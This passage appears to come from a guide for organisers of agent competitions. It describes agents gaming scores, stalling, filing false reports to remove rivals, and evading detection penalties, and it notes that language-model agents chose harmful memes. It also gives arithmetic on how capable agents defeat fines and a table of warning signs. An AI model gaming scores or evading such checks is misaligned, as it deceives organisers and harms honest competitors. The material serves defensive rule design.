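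With language models, the organiser should separately measure what each strategy earns and how often a model chooses it under the contest's prompt, because a model may not choose the strategy that earns the most. In the meme-posting experiment, agents often chose harmful memes even though the best funny ones earned more. A payoff table alone would not have predicted this, though it is a better guide to what developers will do.

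### What a simulation misses

A payoff table covers only the strategies included in it. The 2004 simulations varied how much agents ordered on the first day but included no blocking. They could therefore explain the rush, but they could not have predicted FreeAgent. Manheim (2019), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, uses the term "nearest unblocked strategy" for what an optimiser finds when a rule stops its first choice. After each rule change, the organiser should therefore first test small variations on the exploit it has just closed.

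More capable agents are harder to deter. In the worked example, a fine of 128 was enough to stop agents that could halve the chance of detection at a loss of 4 points. A better agent might cut that chance to a quarter of its original level without losing any points. Its average against an honest opponent would be 70 − 8 = 62, and 40% of the league would end up exploiting. According to Manheim, such failures happen because control is imperfect whenever a system is more complex than the model used to control it.

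An organiser can gauge the threat from future agents by running the search with a weaker model, a stronger one, and the stronger one with ten times as many attempts. If the best exploit earns 2, 9 and 20 points, the rules are unlikely to withstand next year's entrants. If it earns about 2 points each time, a penalty with some margin is more likely to last. Testers who can read the scoring code can also stand in, roughly, for a more capable agent that can't.

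### What to monitor during a competition

Since testing will miss some exploits, the organiser also needs to watch for them once the contest is running. It should record normal values in the trial rounds and look for changes like these:

| Quantity | Change | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Share of removals that a second review finds wrongful | Rises | The detector is too strict, rivals are filing false reports, or few rule-breakers are left to catch |
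| Honest developers who leave | Rises | Deposits, unpaid rounds or mistaken bans take too much from them |
| One agent's variation from match to match | Rises | It is gambling to win or to survive a cut |
| Variation between agents | Falls | They have copied one another or found the same exploit |
| Length of games | Rises, with no more wins | Agents are stalling |
| Share of reports that prove correct | Falls | Agents are using reports to remove rivals |
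| Gap between the score and an independent check | Grows | Agents are gaming the score |

The last row is the most direct sign of gaming. Suppose the average score rises from 60 to 70 over a season, while the average on a hidden test, or in the judgement of expert reviewers, rises only from 58 to 59. The gap grows from 2 points to 11, so most of the apparent progress is probably not real. The results of this check must not affect rewards, as with the second judge proposed earlier.

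If 5% of entries are fake, a random sample of 50 has a 92% chance of including at least one fake, while a sample of ten has only a 40% chance. The organiser should also check every prize-winner.

A reviewer who doesn't know the original decisions should check a random sample of removals to estimate how many were wrongful. Counting successful appeals takes less work but misses wrongly removed developers who leave without appealing. The share of removals that are wrongful can also rise simply because cheating has declined, as in the earlier comparison of groups with 50 and 5 rule-breakers.

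The 2003 supply-chain tournament shows why rankings aren't enough to test a competition's rules. First-day orders averaged about 47,000 and 59,000 components in the two heats of the first semifinal, then nearly 71,000 in the unblocked heat of the second semifinal, where the average agent lost money. The ranking still produced winners, but order volumes and average profits pointed to a problem with the rules.

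When a new strategy appears in the logs, the organiser can add it to the payoff table and estimate how far it will spread. If it would stay rare, closer checks may be enough until the season ends. If it would take over the league, the organiser can simulate a rule change, and how agents are likely to respond, before announcing it.
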